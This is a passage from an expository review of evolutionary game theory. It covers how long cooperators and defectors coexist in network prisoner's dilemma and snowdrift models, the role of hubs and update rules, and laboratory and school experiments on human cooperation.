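Suppose the swings came from many small groups that changed independently and stayed the same size as the population grew. A fivefold increase in population would then shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √5, for example from 0.03 to about 0.013. A fall from 0.03 to 0.02 would be slower, but if the standard deviation kept falling by a third with every fivefold increase, it would be below 0.01 at 125,000 players. These numbers are only illustrations, because the contours don't track one fixed combination of b/c and α.

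Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues also report preliminary signs that total defection gives way to coexistence through a second-order phase transition, in which the share of cooperators grows gradually from zero. The stable mixture they describe shifts towards full cooperation as b/c rises. Fluctuations around a stable mixture normally shrink as the population grows, except close to the transition. If that applies here, cooperators and defectors in a very large population would coexist at steady levels, without system-wide swings. Hubs do not obviously prevent this, because the biggest hub is linked to a smaller fraction of the population as the network grows.

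The test with 100 players is weak evidence about swings in cooperation, although its outcomes matched those of larger networks. If each player cooperated half the time, independently of the others, chance alone would give the fraction of cooperators a standard deviation of 0.05.

### Noise, errors and the starting share

Payoffs had a strong influence even in the runs with α above 1, which Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues describe as weak selection. At b/c = 5, the payoff difference divided by b always lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so at α = 10 each link that can switch does so with a probability between 0.47 and 0.53, whatever the player earns. But the player still copies its highest-earning neighbour, and noise does not affect that choice. Payoffs therefore determine the direction of every change, which may be why the regimes appeared in the same order.

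Having a separate strategy for each neighbour matters more at high noise, where a player with four links to switch will switch all or none of them in only one case in eight. At the low noise of the main simulations, one strategy per player and one per neighbour often lead to the same result, so high noise would be a better setting for comparing them.

In another variant, each link had its own switching probability, based on the payoff of the neighbour at its other end. The same regimes appeared, but at different values of b/c and α.

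The test of copying errors was mild. A link that was due to switch took a random strategy with a probability of up to 10%. A random strategy is the intended one half the time, so an error rate of 10% blocks only about one switch in 20. As described, the errors affect only links that are about to change, so they could not bring back a strategy that had disappeared, whereas the random flips in the simulations by Holme and colleagues could.

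The starting share of cooperation had a sharper effect, with a 10% threshold for full cooperation at point C. If 10% of the 4,000 strategies are cooperative and assigned at random, both players cooperate on only about 20 of the 2,000 links. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues also report that full defection always follows below 10%, but they do not make clear whether this applies at every b/c. They report no such threshold for point B, so we do not know whether coexistence there depends on how the population starts.

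### Introspective players

If an introspective player has earned more per link by cooperating than by defecting, its defecting links may switch to cooperation. Otherwise, its cooperative links may switch to defection.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a player might cooperate with two neighbours, earning 4 and −1, and defect against two others, earning 5 and 0. Cooperation then averages 1.5 and defection 2.5, so at α = 0.048 each cooperative link turns to defection with probability 0.985.

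All of a player's links that change in one round change in the same direction, and each link that can change does so with a probability of at least one half, so the player soon treats everyone alike. Copying the best neighbour also moves all links in one direction, but the best neighbour may cooperate in one round and defect in the next, which can make the player mixed again. An introspective player has nothing to compare once it uses only one strategy.

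The rule does not define the average payoff of a strategy that the player no longer uses. If we count it as zero, a player who defects against everyone never changes, because defection cannot earn less than zero. A player who cooperates with everyone changes only if their average payoff falls below zero, which happens when the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate is below c/b. Introspective players can then become permanent defectors but cannot change back.

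This would explain why full cooperation disappears. If players have four neighbours, strategies start out random and b/c is above 3, cooperation does better than defection for only about 40% of players, counting those who happen to start with the same strategy for every neighbour. The other 60% move towards defection. If half the population is introspective, about 30% of all players become permanent defectors, and total cooperation cannot rise much above 70%. With 5% or 10% introspective players, cooperation could reach 97% or 94% by the same estimate, which is hard to distinguish from the original result.

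The coexistence that remains with 50% introspective players may therefore have a different cause from the coexistence at point B. Permanent defectors who copy nobody would prevent defection from dying out, much as stubborn voters prevent consensus in the voter model. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues observed system-wide shifts with 5% and 10% introspective players. For 50%, they report only that both strategies survive, and their maps for these runs show average cooperation but not its fluctuations.

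### Replacing the worst link

Other models of neighbour-specific play use different update rules, which change both the level of cooperation and whether it can swing. In one of the earliest, by Wardil and da Silva, a player who copies a strategy uses it only on the link where that player currently earns the least. *Adoption of simultaneous different strategies against different opponents enhances cooperation* (2009) applied this rule to a square lattice and a ring. Cooperation dominated, and it survived even when the temptation to defect was very large or when players sometimes misjudged which link was their worst.

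In their later work on populations where everyone plays with everyone, Wardil and da Silva found that the value of T made no difference, because players can punish an exploiter without harming their other partnerships. If one defector joins 99 cooperators at T = 2, the cooperators who copy it start defecting on their worst link, the one to the defector. This continues until about 49 players still cooperate with the defector, at which point it earns no more than they do. The other players all keep cooperating with one another.

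Here the order of updating determines whether cooperators and defectors coexist or cooperation takes over. When players update one at a time, two partners who defect against each other cannot return to cooperation, because the first to cooperate would be exploited and that link would become its worst. When everyone updates together, both partners may switch in the same round, and cooperation between them is then permanent, so cooperation slowly takes over.

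In the paper's approximate equations, mutual cooperation grows at a rate proportional to 1/N⁴ once exploitation has almost disappeared. A population of 100 would therefore need about 39 times as long as a population of 40 for the same growth. In a very large population, synchronous updating would look like coexistence in any feasible simulation.

The published curves are averages over 100 runs, so they would hide swings that happened at different times in different runs. Large swings are impossible under this rule anyway, because mutual cooperation never breaks down. According to Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, Wardil and da Silva later extended their results to heterogeneous networks.

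### Interactive diversity

In Su's model of "interactive diversity", players can use a different strategy on each link and choose whom to copy for each link. The simulations covered a well-mixed population of 200 and regular, random, small-world and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived at higher temptations to defect on all of them than when each player had one strategy.

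Su also varied the mean degree, with payoffs equivalent to a b/c of about 34, 21 and 11. Cooperation fell sharply as the network approached full connection if each player had a single strategy, but a considerable amount remained if players had separate strategies for different neighbours. Players in a cooperating group could then defect against outsiders, so extra links exposed them to less exploitation. This protection is weaker in the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, where a player who copies cooperation may extend it to every neighbour, including those who defect.

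For two linked hubs with shared neighbours, Su derived the point at which separate strategies begin to help. Let r be c/(b − c), so that T = 1 + r and S = −r. Suppose that the larger hub has 60 neighbours, shares 10 of them with the other hub, and has just become a cooperator. It earns 1 from each shared neighbour and from the other hub, and loses r to each of its 49 remaining neighbours, who defect. Each of these defectors earns 1 + r from the hub. The hub can convert them only if

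11 − 49r > 1 + r

which means that r must be below 0.2, or b/c above 6. With one strategy per player, cooperation drops abruptly near this value. With separate strategies it declines smoothly, and it is higher than in the single-strategy case once r exceeds 0.2.

The results were much the same when players updated only a quarter of their links per round, or when they updated one at a time. Su ran each population for a million rounds and then averaged cooperation over 5,000 more, which shows the long-run level but not whether cooperation swung around it. Su notes that populations on the two-hub network become trapped in fixed arrangements because players never copy someone who earned less. Under the Fermi rule they escape, but average cooperation stays similar. The averages do not show whether the escape leads to steady switching or to larger swings.

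Su, Li and Wang (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation with interactive identity and diversity*, mixed players who treat all their neighbours alike with players who use a separate strategy for each neighbour. On networks where players have similar degrees, a small fraction of players with separate strategies was enough to stabilise cooperation, even with noise. On heterogeneous networks, cooperation survived over a wider range of payoffs if the hubs had separate strategies. However, the neighbours of these hubs did not all behave alike, and cooperation stayed below its highest level, which it reached when the hubs treated everyone alike and the other players had separate strategies. The main findings concern the level and stability of cooperation and do not include any swings.

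### Links as players

*Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats the links themselves as the players. All the links at one node form a group, so each link belongs to two groups. A cooperating link contributes 1 to each group, and a defecting link contributes nothing. The total in each group is multiplied by r and shared equally among all its links. Since a link has only one strategy, one end cannot cooperate while the other defects, as can happen in the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues.

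Links switch strategy at a rate proportional to the payoff they would gain, and do not copy one another. If every node has k links, a cooperating link gets back r/k of its own contribution from each group, so cooperation gives the higher payoff whenever r > k, whatever the other links do. In simulations with 100 nodes of degree 8, cooperation jumped from zero at r = 8 to 100% at r = 8.1.

This boundary moves in exact proportion to the degree k, unlike the boundary in the neighbour-specific model. When r is below k, all links end up defecting, and when r = k, the share of cooperators stays at its initial value. For networks with unequal degrees, the condition for full cooperation is that r exceeds the largest degree, so a single hub can raise the threshold for the whole network.

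The two strategies can coexist if each node can support only a limited number of cooperating links. If a group exceeds the limit, none of its links receives anything. With a limit of four on a network of degree 8, and r between 8 and 16, the share of links that cooperate settles somewhat below half. Wu and colleagues obtained a similar result on heterogeneous networks by setting r at each node to between one and two times the node's degree.

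In Wu and colleagues' equation without the limit, the share of cooperators approaches 0 or 1 exponentially, so it cannot swing back and forth. When the limit applies, links might repeatedly join and leave a group as the group passes it, but the simulations were not designed to detect this. Wu and colleagues treated a run as settled once the number of cooperators had stayed the same for 500 iterations, which would never happen in a population that kept swinging.

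## How long coexistence lasts in a finite population

If players are still switching strategies when a simulation stops, they might settle later or never. In the two-hub network they never settle, because the payoff-gap rule prevents the population from becoming all cooperators or all defectors. If players can also copy a neighbour who earned less, a finite population without random flips must eventually become uniform, but this may take far longer than any simulation.

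### Why the mixture must end

Suppose players on a connected network use the Fermi rule and update one at a time. While both strategies exist, at least one link joins a cooperator to a defector. That defector could update next, pick that cooperator and copy it, because the Fermi rule gives every copy a positive probability. This adds one cooperator, and the argument can be repeated until no defectors remain. A population of N players can therefore reach total cooperation in at most N − 1 updates, and the same is true of total defection.

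If only Ben and Cleo defect in the seven-player network, with T = 1.5 and α = 1, the chance that the next two updates turn both into cooperators is about 1 in 106.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that such a process ends with probability 1. If, for example, the chance that any mixed population is still mixed after m steps is at most 0.99, then it is at most 0.99² after 2m steps, 0.99³ after 3m steps, and so on towards zero.

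The proof requires that every mixture of strategies can reach a uniform state. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) guarantees this with a "Fixation Axiom", under which at least one player's strategy can spread to everyone through a series of copies that are possible whatever strategies the players have. The Fermi rule satisfies this on any connected network. The payoff-gap rule and the rule of copying the best neighbour do not, because they forbid copying a lower earner. Whether a population can still become uniform under those rules depends on the network.

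Random strategy flips allow a population to leave a uniform state of all cooperators or all defectors. The same work proves that as flips become rarer, the population's long-run distribution concentrates on these two states. Flips therefore guarantee that both strategies keep reappearing, but whether they are usually present together depends on how long a mixture lasts compared with the time between flips.

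### The average wait

If a mixture of cooperators and defectors has the same chance q of ending in every step, it lasts 1/q steps on average. At q = 0.001 the average is 1,000 steps, but 37% of runs last longer and 10% end within about 105 steps.

In a real model, the chance of ending depends on the current arrangement of strategies. We can list all the mixed arrangements and write the probabilities of moving from each one to each other one in a matrix Q. The average number of steps from each starting arrangement is then

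waits = (I − Q)⁻¹ × (a column of ones)

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + Q + Q² + …, which adds up the chances of still being in each mixed arrangement after 0, 1, 2 and more steps.

For example, suppose three players are all linked to one another and play the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. They add up their payoffs and update one at a time by the Fermi rule with α = 1. Only the number of cooperators matters, so there are two mixed states, one with a single cooperator and one with two.

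| Cooperators now | One cooperator next | Two cooperators next | Uniform next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.667 | 0.061 |

The four numbers in the middle columns form Q. The formula gives an average wait of 6.0 updates starting from one cooperator and 7.9 starting from two.

If the population stays mixed for a while, its starting point stops mattering, and the chance that coexistence ends at the next update becomes constant. This chance is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of Q. Here the eigenvalue is 0.852, so the chance is 0.148 and coexistence lasts another 6.75 updates on average.

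### How the wait grows with population size

Suppose q = (1/2)^N, so that it halves with each added player. The average wait is then about a million steps for 20 players and about a trillion for 40. In simulations of a million steps each, a population of 20 would become uniform in about six runs out of ten, and a population of 40 in about one run in a million.

A well-mixed snowdrift game can behave almost exactly like this. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, cooperators earn 0.5 − x more than defectors per meeting when their share is x. If players average their payoffs and use the Fermi rule, the number of cooperators is exp((0.5 − x)/α) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Cooperators disappear when their share falls from one half to zero, and multiplying the odds of a fall over those N/2 steps gives a factor of exp(−N/(8α)). At α = 0.18, this factor halves with each added player.

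Growth of this kind requires payoffs that pull the population back towards a mixture. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports that, without any effect of payoffs, a single mutant's strategy takes about N² updates to take over, or about 1,000 rounds for 1,000 players. It describes the times in games that favour coexistence as "astronomical". *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) finds that this time grows only in proportion to the size of the system if the two strategies lie on the same side of the equilibrium mixture. It grows exponentially if they lie on opposite sides, as always cooperating and always defecting do in the snowdrift game.

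### A plateau that looks like a final state

Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, measured how long populations on networks took to reach a state where every player used the same strategy. They simulated the snowdrift game, the T version of the prisoner's dilemma, and a public goods game in which players could stay out for a small fixed payoff. Players were on square lattices or scale-free networks with a mean degree of about 4 and updated by the Fermi rule with α = 0.1. The lattices in the snowdrift tests had only 9, 16, 25 or 36 players, so that many of the runs could reach a uniform state.

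One strategy took over quickly at many payoffs, but the average time this took over 100 runs rose sharply at certain critical payoffs. This happened in all three games on lattices, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game on scale-free networks. As populations grew, the times on the slow side of the rise became too long to simulate.

A gradual change in payoffs can have a sudden effect because the wait grows steeply as the eigenvalue approaches 1. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the wait from 100 steps to 1,000. For lattices of 9 and 16 players, Cheng and colleagues calculated the eigenvalue from the full matrix, which has 65,534 rows for 16 players. The predicted waits were close to the averages of 1,000 simulated runs, and the rise was sharp when noise was low. They speculate that the rise becomes a true phase transition in an infinitely large network, but lattices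 this small cannot show that.

They also averaged the share of cooperators over 1,000 runs. The average soon reached a plateau, stayed there for a long time, and then moved towards its final value. Single runs fluctuated widely around the plateau. In a snowdrift game on a lattice of 36 players, with payoffs equivalent to T = 1.41 and S = 0.59, Cheng and colleagues predicted the height of the plateau from a modified game in which they returned the population to its previous arrangement whenever it became uniform.

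This shortcut can mislead if mixtures are short-lived. De Oliveira and Dickman, in *How to simulate the quasi-stationary state*, note that the previous arrangement is only one step from the absorbing state, so the method gives too much weight to arrangements close to that state. They instead restart from an arrangement chosen at random from those the run visited earlier. In their tests on a model of spreading activity, this matched conventional simulations and took about a tenth of the computing time at the critical point. The two restart methods agree when mixtures last a long time.

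Cheng and colleagues argue that many earlier studies, including Szabó and Tőke's lattice simulations, mistook the plateau for the stable level of cooperation. Their criticism of the lattice simulations is correct in principle, since the players used the Fermi rule. But in the middle of the coexistence range, a mixture of at least 40,000 players probably lasts too long for its eventual end to matter in practice. The criticism applies less well to another of their examples, Santos and Pacheco's study, which used the payoff-gap rule, under which a mixture can be permanent on some networks.

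Even very long simulations can end while cooperators and defectors still coexist. Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, simulated death–birth updating on cycles and square lattices where cooperators on "rich" sites gave larger benefits than those on "poor" sites. For the first 100 million steps, cooperation grew similarly whether the two kinds of site alternated or formed separate blocks. Populations with alternating sites then quickly reached full cooperation. With separate blocks, cooperation often levelled off, and on the cycle it could stay near one half until the runs ended at a billion steps, even at b/c between 8 and 16.

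The arrangement of sites changed a single cooperator's chance of taking over by less than 10% and barely changed the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c at which selection favours cooperation, but it changed the waiting time by orders of magnitude.

### What hubs do to the wait

Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied how hubs affect how long coexistence lasts in snowdrift games. In their model, each step picks a random link. If the link joins a cooperator to a defector, one of the two replaces the other, and the player with the higher fitness is slightly more likely to win. We call this link updating. Fitness depends on the share of cooperators in the whole population, so hubs don't earn more than other players, and the network only determines who can replace whom.

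They concluded from a weak-selection calculation and simulations of 400 to 4,000 players that hubs make a population behave like a smaller one. The logarithm of the coexistence time then grows as the population size N raised to a power below 1, rather than in proportion to N, which is called stretched exponential growth. They reported the same result for various other update rules.

Mobilia and Assaf, who wrote the original paper, withdrew this result for link updating in a follow-up with Sabsovich, *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* (2017). Their simulations of far larger networks showed plain exponential growth of coexistence time with population size, as in a well-mixed population. The earlier networks had been too small to show the long-run pattern. The original calculation had also assumed that, without selection, the share of cooperators stays constant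 on average when each player is weighted by its degree. Under link updating, the unweighted share stays constant instead.

Stretched exponential growth does occur under the voter rule, in which a random player picks a random neighbour and may copy its strategy, with a probability that falls as the player's own fitness rises. The seven-player network shows why the two rules differ. If we ignore payoffs, Ana takes part in six out of seven steps under link updating, because she is on six of the seven links, but she copies a neighbour as often as a neighbour copies her.

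Under the voter rule, all players update equally often. In an average round, Ana copies one neighbour, while the others copy her five times, because four players have no other neighbour and Ben and Cleo each copy her half the time. A chance change in her strategy therefore affects the population much more than a change in anyone else's.

To measure this effect, we can count each player in proportion to its degree. A switch by a player of degree k then moves the share of cooperators by k/(N × mean degree). The random variation from all players together is the same as in a well-mixed population of size

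N_eff = N × (mean degree)² / (mean of the squared degrees)

N_eff is N divided by η, the measure of unequal degrees that Wang and colleagues used in their threshold. The seven-player network has a mean degree of 2 and a mean squared degree of 6.9, so N_eff is about 4.1. The formula assumes that players' degrees are unrelated to their neighbours' degrees, so it gives only a rough estimate for such a small network.

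The pull towards the mixture is as strong as before, but the random variation is larger, so the population reaches a uniform state sooner. The logarithm of this time is proportional to N_eff, the strength of selection, and the square of the distance between the mixture and the uniform state. If the mixture has 40% cooperators and the population starts with at least that many, the relevant uniform state is total defection.

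How N_eff grows with N depends on the degree distribution. Suppose the number of players with degree k falls as 1/k^g. If g is above 3, hubs are too rare to affect the scaling, and N_eff is proportional to N. At g = 3, as in Barabási–Albert networks, N_eff grows only slightly slower, as N/ln N. If g is between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree grows with the network, and N_eff grows as N to the power 2(g − 2)/(g − 1).

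Sabsovich and colleagues tested this on networks of 20,000 to 160,000 players. They ran up to 200 simulations on each of eight networks for every combination of settings. The last column of the table uses the predicted powers to estimate the wait for 100,000 players, assuming a wait of 22,000 rounds for 10,000 players.

| Update rule | g | Predicted power of N | Measured power | Wait for 100,000 players |
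|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 10⁹ rounds |
| Voter | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 10²⁰ rounds |
| Voter | 2.8 | 0.89 | 0.87 ± 0.19 | 10³³ rounds |
| Link | 2.2 to 3 | 1 | 0.99 to 1.03 | 10⁴³ rounds |

Hubs make coexistence much shorter under the voter rule, though in most cases it still lasts far longer than any simulation can run. They also make the cooperation share fluctuate more during the plateau. With ten times as many players, the standard deviation of that share falls by a factor of 3.2 under link updating but only 2.2 under the voter rule at g = 2.5.

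These results hold for weak selection. The calculation depends on cooperation evening out across players of different degrees before selection takes effect, which no longer happened when Sabsovich and colleagues made selection 100 times stronger. The results also leave out the high payoffs that hubs can earn from their neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations by Pinheiro and colleagues, where hubs did earn more, scale-free networks had no stable balance point.

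### The million-step run of the neighbour-specific model

In the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, total cooperation and total defection are both absorbing states. At point B, where the majority kept changing, they followed the fluctuations for about a million iterations, 100 times as long as their standard runs, and concluded that they are "really persistent".

A run of this length gives only a lower limit on the mixture's average lifetime. If the mixture survives one run of a million steps, we can be about 95% confident that its average lifetime is above 330,000 steps, because a mixture with a shorter average lifetime would survive that long less than 5% of the time. Ten such runs would raise the limit to about 3.3 million steps. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues do not state how many runs they extended or show how the lifetime changes with population size.

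We also don't know whether coexistence has to end in this model. The proof that it must end under the Fermi rule requires that any player can copy any neighbour, but here players copy only their highest-earning neighbour.

The pair of linked defectors described earlier shows that the proof can fail. Each of the two can copy only the other, and everyone else's best neighbour is a cooperator, so no one can change strategy. This mixture is an absorbing state, and a population that reaches it never becomes uniform.

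Three outcomes are therefore possible at point B: the population eventually becomes uniform, it freezes in a mixture, or it keeps switching forever because it cannot reach any absorbing state. The simulations do not show which one occurs.

If the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, this should be observable in small networks. Suppose the share of cooperators varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.04 for 1,000 players, and the standard deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of population size. A uniform state is then 12.5 standard deviations from the average for 1,000 players but only about 4 for 100. If the share followed a normal distribution, the expected time to reach a uniform state would double with about every nine added players.

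This is only a rough estimate, because the normal distribution is unreliable so far from its centre, but it suggests that we could measure the lifetimes of populations of 50 to 150 players. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues do not report whether any mixture ended in their test with 100 players.

### What to report before calling a mixture stable

A simulation study should first establish which states are absorbing and whether the population can reach them from every mixture. For a copying rule like Fermi's, the general proof is enough. For other rules, researchers can check every arrangement on a small network. In the neighbour-specific model, the seven-player network has seven links and 14 strategies, so there are only 16,384 arrangements to check.

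The study should report the number of runs, their length in rounds, and how many ended in each uniform state. An average over all runs can hide these endings, as some of Pinheiro and Hartmann's averages near one half did. An average over only the surviving runs, like the one Kargaran and colleagues used for long-term cooperation, should be reported with the number of surviving runs.

Runs that have not ended also help us estimate how long coexistence lasts. If the chance of ending is the same at every step, we can estimate the average wait by dividing the total number of steps across all runs by the number of runs that ended. Suppose that 100 runs have a limit of a million steps, and five of them end after 400,000 steps on average. The total is 97 million steps, so the estimated wait is about 19 million steps, far longer than any single run.

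*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (2026) checks its estimate of the average duration without assuming a constant chance of a run ending. It counts each unfinished run as if it had ended at the time limit, then repeats the estimate with longer limits. In one case with 10,000 runs, raising the limit from 300 million to 3 billion generations left only two runs unfinished and increased the estimate by 1.7 million generations, to about 13.3 million. The estimate was probably close to the true average because it had nearly stopped growing, but finite simulations cannot prove such conclusions, according to the paper.

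Most importantly, a study should measure the time until one strategy takes over at several population sizes. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) describes coexistence in a population of fixed size as "necessarily 'metastable'", meaning that it lasts a long time but eventually ends. In that model, the distinction between coexistence and takeover is well defined only by how the time to takeover grows with population size. The range of sizes has to be wide, since networks of 400 to 4,000 players were too small to show the correct growth in this time when links were updated.

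Researchers need large populations to find a mixture's composition and much smaller ones to measure how long it lasts. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) warns that in games with three or more strategies, one may die out early in a small system, so a mixture that would be stable in a larger system never appears. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) therefore used lattices of 160,000 to 36 million players and let the population settle for 10,000 to a million rounds.

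## People playing the dilemma on networks

Researchers choose how players update their strategies in a simulation, but in an experiment they have to infer this from the players' moves. The players in an experiment are volunteers who play for money on a network that exists only in software.

### A lattice against a network with hubs

The largest such test up to that time took place in December 2011 in 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 pupils on a square lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a heterogeneous network, where each had between 2 and 16.

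Each pupil chose one move per round and played it against all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. This is the T version with T = 10/7, or about 1.43. Neighbours stayed the same for 51 rounds. In a second phase of 59 rounds, the software moved everyone to a new position before each round.

In the first phase, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. In the second phase, cooperation was already low at the start. All pupils played the phases in the same order, so the low start could reflect experience as well as the reshuffling.

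Copying models predict a large difference between scale-free networks and lattices. At T = 1.43, at least 90% of players were permanent cooperators in the scale-free simulations by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, while cooperators and defectors coexisted on Szabó and Tőke's lattice.

However, the experiment was a weak test of how hubs affect cooperation. Its degree distribution implies that more than half the pupils on the heterogeneous network had just two neighbours, and only about 3% had ten or more. The display also hid the hubs' high earnings by rescaling each neighbour's payoff to the viewer's own number of links. If a neighbour with two links earned 10, a pupil with five links saw 25. Pupils could therefore compare only earnings per link, and in simulations, averaging payoffs removes most of the hubs' advantage. Even pupils who imitated perfectly might have cooperated about equally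 on both networks.

### How the pupils chose their next move

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted straight lines to how often pupils cooperated, given their own last move and the fraction of their neighbours who had just cooperated. The table gives the chance, read off these lines, that a pupil cooperates next.

| Network and last move | No neighbour cooperated | Half cooperated | All cooperated |
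|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Heterogeneous, cooperated | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| Heterogeneous, defected | 31% | 30% | 28% |

Pupils who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if their neighbours had cooperated. Pupils who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate if their neighbours had, and on the lattice they were less likely to. This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation. As a check, the researchers moved each pupil's whole series of moves to a random position a million times. The dependence on neighbours disappeared, but the dependence on the pupil's own last move remained.

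These lines imply that about 37% of pupils changed their move between one round and the next, on either network. On average, pupils cooperated for two rounds in a row before switching and defected for a little over three. The software chose a move for pupils who took longer than 20 seconds, about one move in ten, but it reversed their previous move in only a tenth of those cases.

Pupils also differed in how often they cooperated. A few cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, a sizeable group in less than 20%, and most fell in between. The group that rarely cooperated grew during the experiment. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the slow decline in cooperation to conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors.

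The shallow slopes explain why the network mattered so little. When the share of cooperating neighbours rises from 20% to 50%, a pupil who has just cooperated becomes only about 4 percentage points more likely to cooperate again. On the lattice, the same rise makes a pupil who has just defected about 4 points less likely to cooperate. A cluster of cooperators therefore does little to keep its members cooperating. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result. When its model players behaved as people had in earlier experiments, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

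In one of those earlier experiments, 169 students in Madrid played on a lattice with eight neighbours each, for the same relative payoffs. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) reports that cooperation declined to a low level but did not vanish. Many students mostly defected, fewer mostly cooperated, and a large group responded to what others did.

### A fixed network that sustained cooperation

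Rand, Nowak and colleagues got a different result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They placed players in a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. A cooperator paid 10 units per neighbour, and each neighbour received b units. As in Aragón, each player made one choice for all neighbours, then saw what those neighbours had chosen and earned.

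In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played in groups of about eight, each student with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when players' positions were fixed and declined when the software reshuffled them. Unlike in Aragón, different groups played the two versions, so experience with one version could not affect play in the other.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, in 48 groups that played for 15 rounds. Rand and colleagues tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Three of the nine combinations satisfy b/c > k, the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for a copying model. Cooperation fell at first and then showed no significant trend in those three, but kept falling in the other six. Reshuffling the players made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

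Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was above k. In those groups, defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators, whereas elsewhere they did.

Individuals still switched strategies, even in the groups with stable cooperation, where b/c > k. In those groups, a cooperator whose neighbors all cooperated defected in the next round 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other groups. Defectors whose neighbors all defected switched to cooperation about 16% to 17% of the time in both cases.

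### Why the two results differ

The b/c rule explains most of the earlier failures. For general payoffs, the condition becomes

(T + R − S − P) / (T + P − R − S) > k

With the Madrid payoffs, the left side is 17/3, or about 5.7, which is less than the eight neighbours each student had. The Aragón experiment had the same relative payoffs, but its players had only four neighbours on the lattice and about three on average on the other network. It therefore met the condition, but cooperation still declined.

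| | Aragón | Rand and colleagues, laboratory | Rand and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,229 | 109 | 1,163 |
| Separate groups | 2 | 13 | 48 |
| Neighbours per player | 4, or 2 to 16 | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 | 15 |
| Cost of cooperating with a defector | None | 10 units | 10 units |

Rand and colleagues suggest that chance differences between groups could have affected the result in Aragón, where the experiment had only one group on each network, and that school pupils may experiment more than adults. The pupils' moves fit the second explanation. According to the fitted line for the lattice, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected about 42% of the time, eight times as often as in the stable groups on the rings. Such neighbourhoods were rare, so the 42% figure is uncertain, but the gap is large.

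Random changes of this kind break up clusters, so in theory b/c must be higher when they are common. At a rate of 5.1%, b/c has to exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. All three stable combinations met these stricter conditions.

People may also follow the b/c rule without copying anyone. If b/c > k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than they pay. At b = 60, c = 10 and k = 4, they receive 60 and pay 40. Rand and colleagues suggest that people might cooperate as long as their payoff from doing so is not negative. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperators in Aragón could never earn less than zero, yet most pupils stopped cooperating.

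### The same people for a month

Fifty rounds take at most about half an hour, which may be too short for people to settle on a way of playing. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people over 20 consecutive weekdays. They played up to 400 ten-round games, each against a randomly chosen partner, so there was no network.

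Players knew that each game would end after round ten, so they were tempted to defect near the end. Cooperation started high in each game, dropped in the last rounds and jumped back up when the next game began. These swings came from the length of the game, unlike the system-wide shifts in the models.

During the first week, players defected earlier and earlier. From about day 7, the round of first defection no longer changed significantly from day to day. The overall cooperation rate in the longer experiment never fell below 84%, although researchers who had watched people play only 20 to 30 games had predicted that cooperation would eventually unravel completely.

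Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of games after the first week, these players cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the others every day from the second day on. The other players gained by defecting late in the game, but if they had defected too early, they would have lost several rounds of cooperation with a resilient partner.

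To test whether the slowdown was permanent, Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players, 40 of whom were always resilient. The rest used their past partners' moves to estimate how others would play, and tended to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Cooperation in the last three rounds remained stable for at least 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. With fewer than about 10% resilient players, cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round.

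Like the permanent cooperators in network simulations, resilient cooperators are a minority that does not give in and so sustains cooperation among the others. But permanent cooperators earn enough to have no reason to copy a defector, whereas resilient cooperators persisted even though defectors earned more. The simulation assumes that resilient cooperators would never give up, which 20 days of play cannot confirm.

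### A separate move for each neighbour

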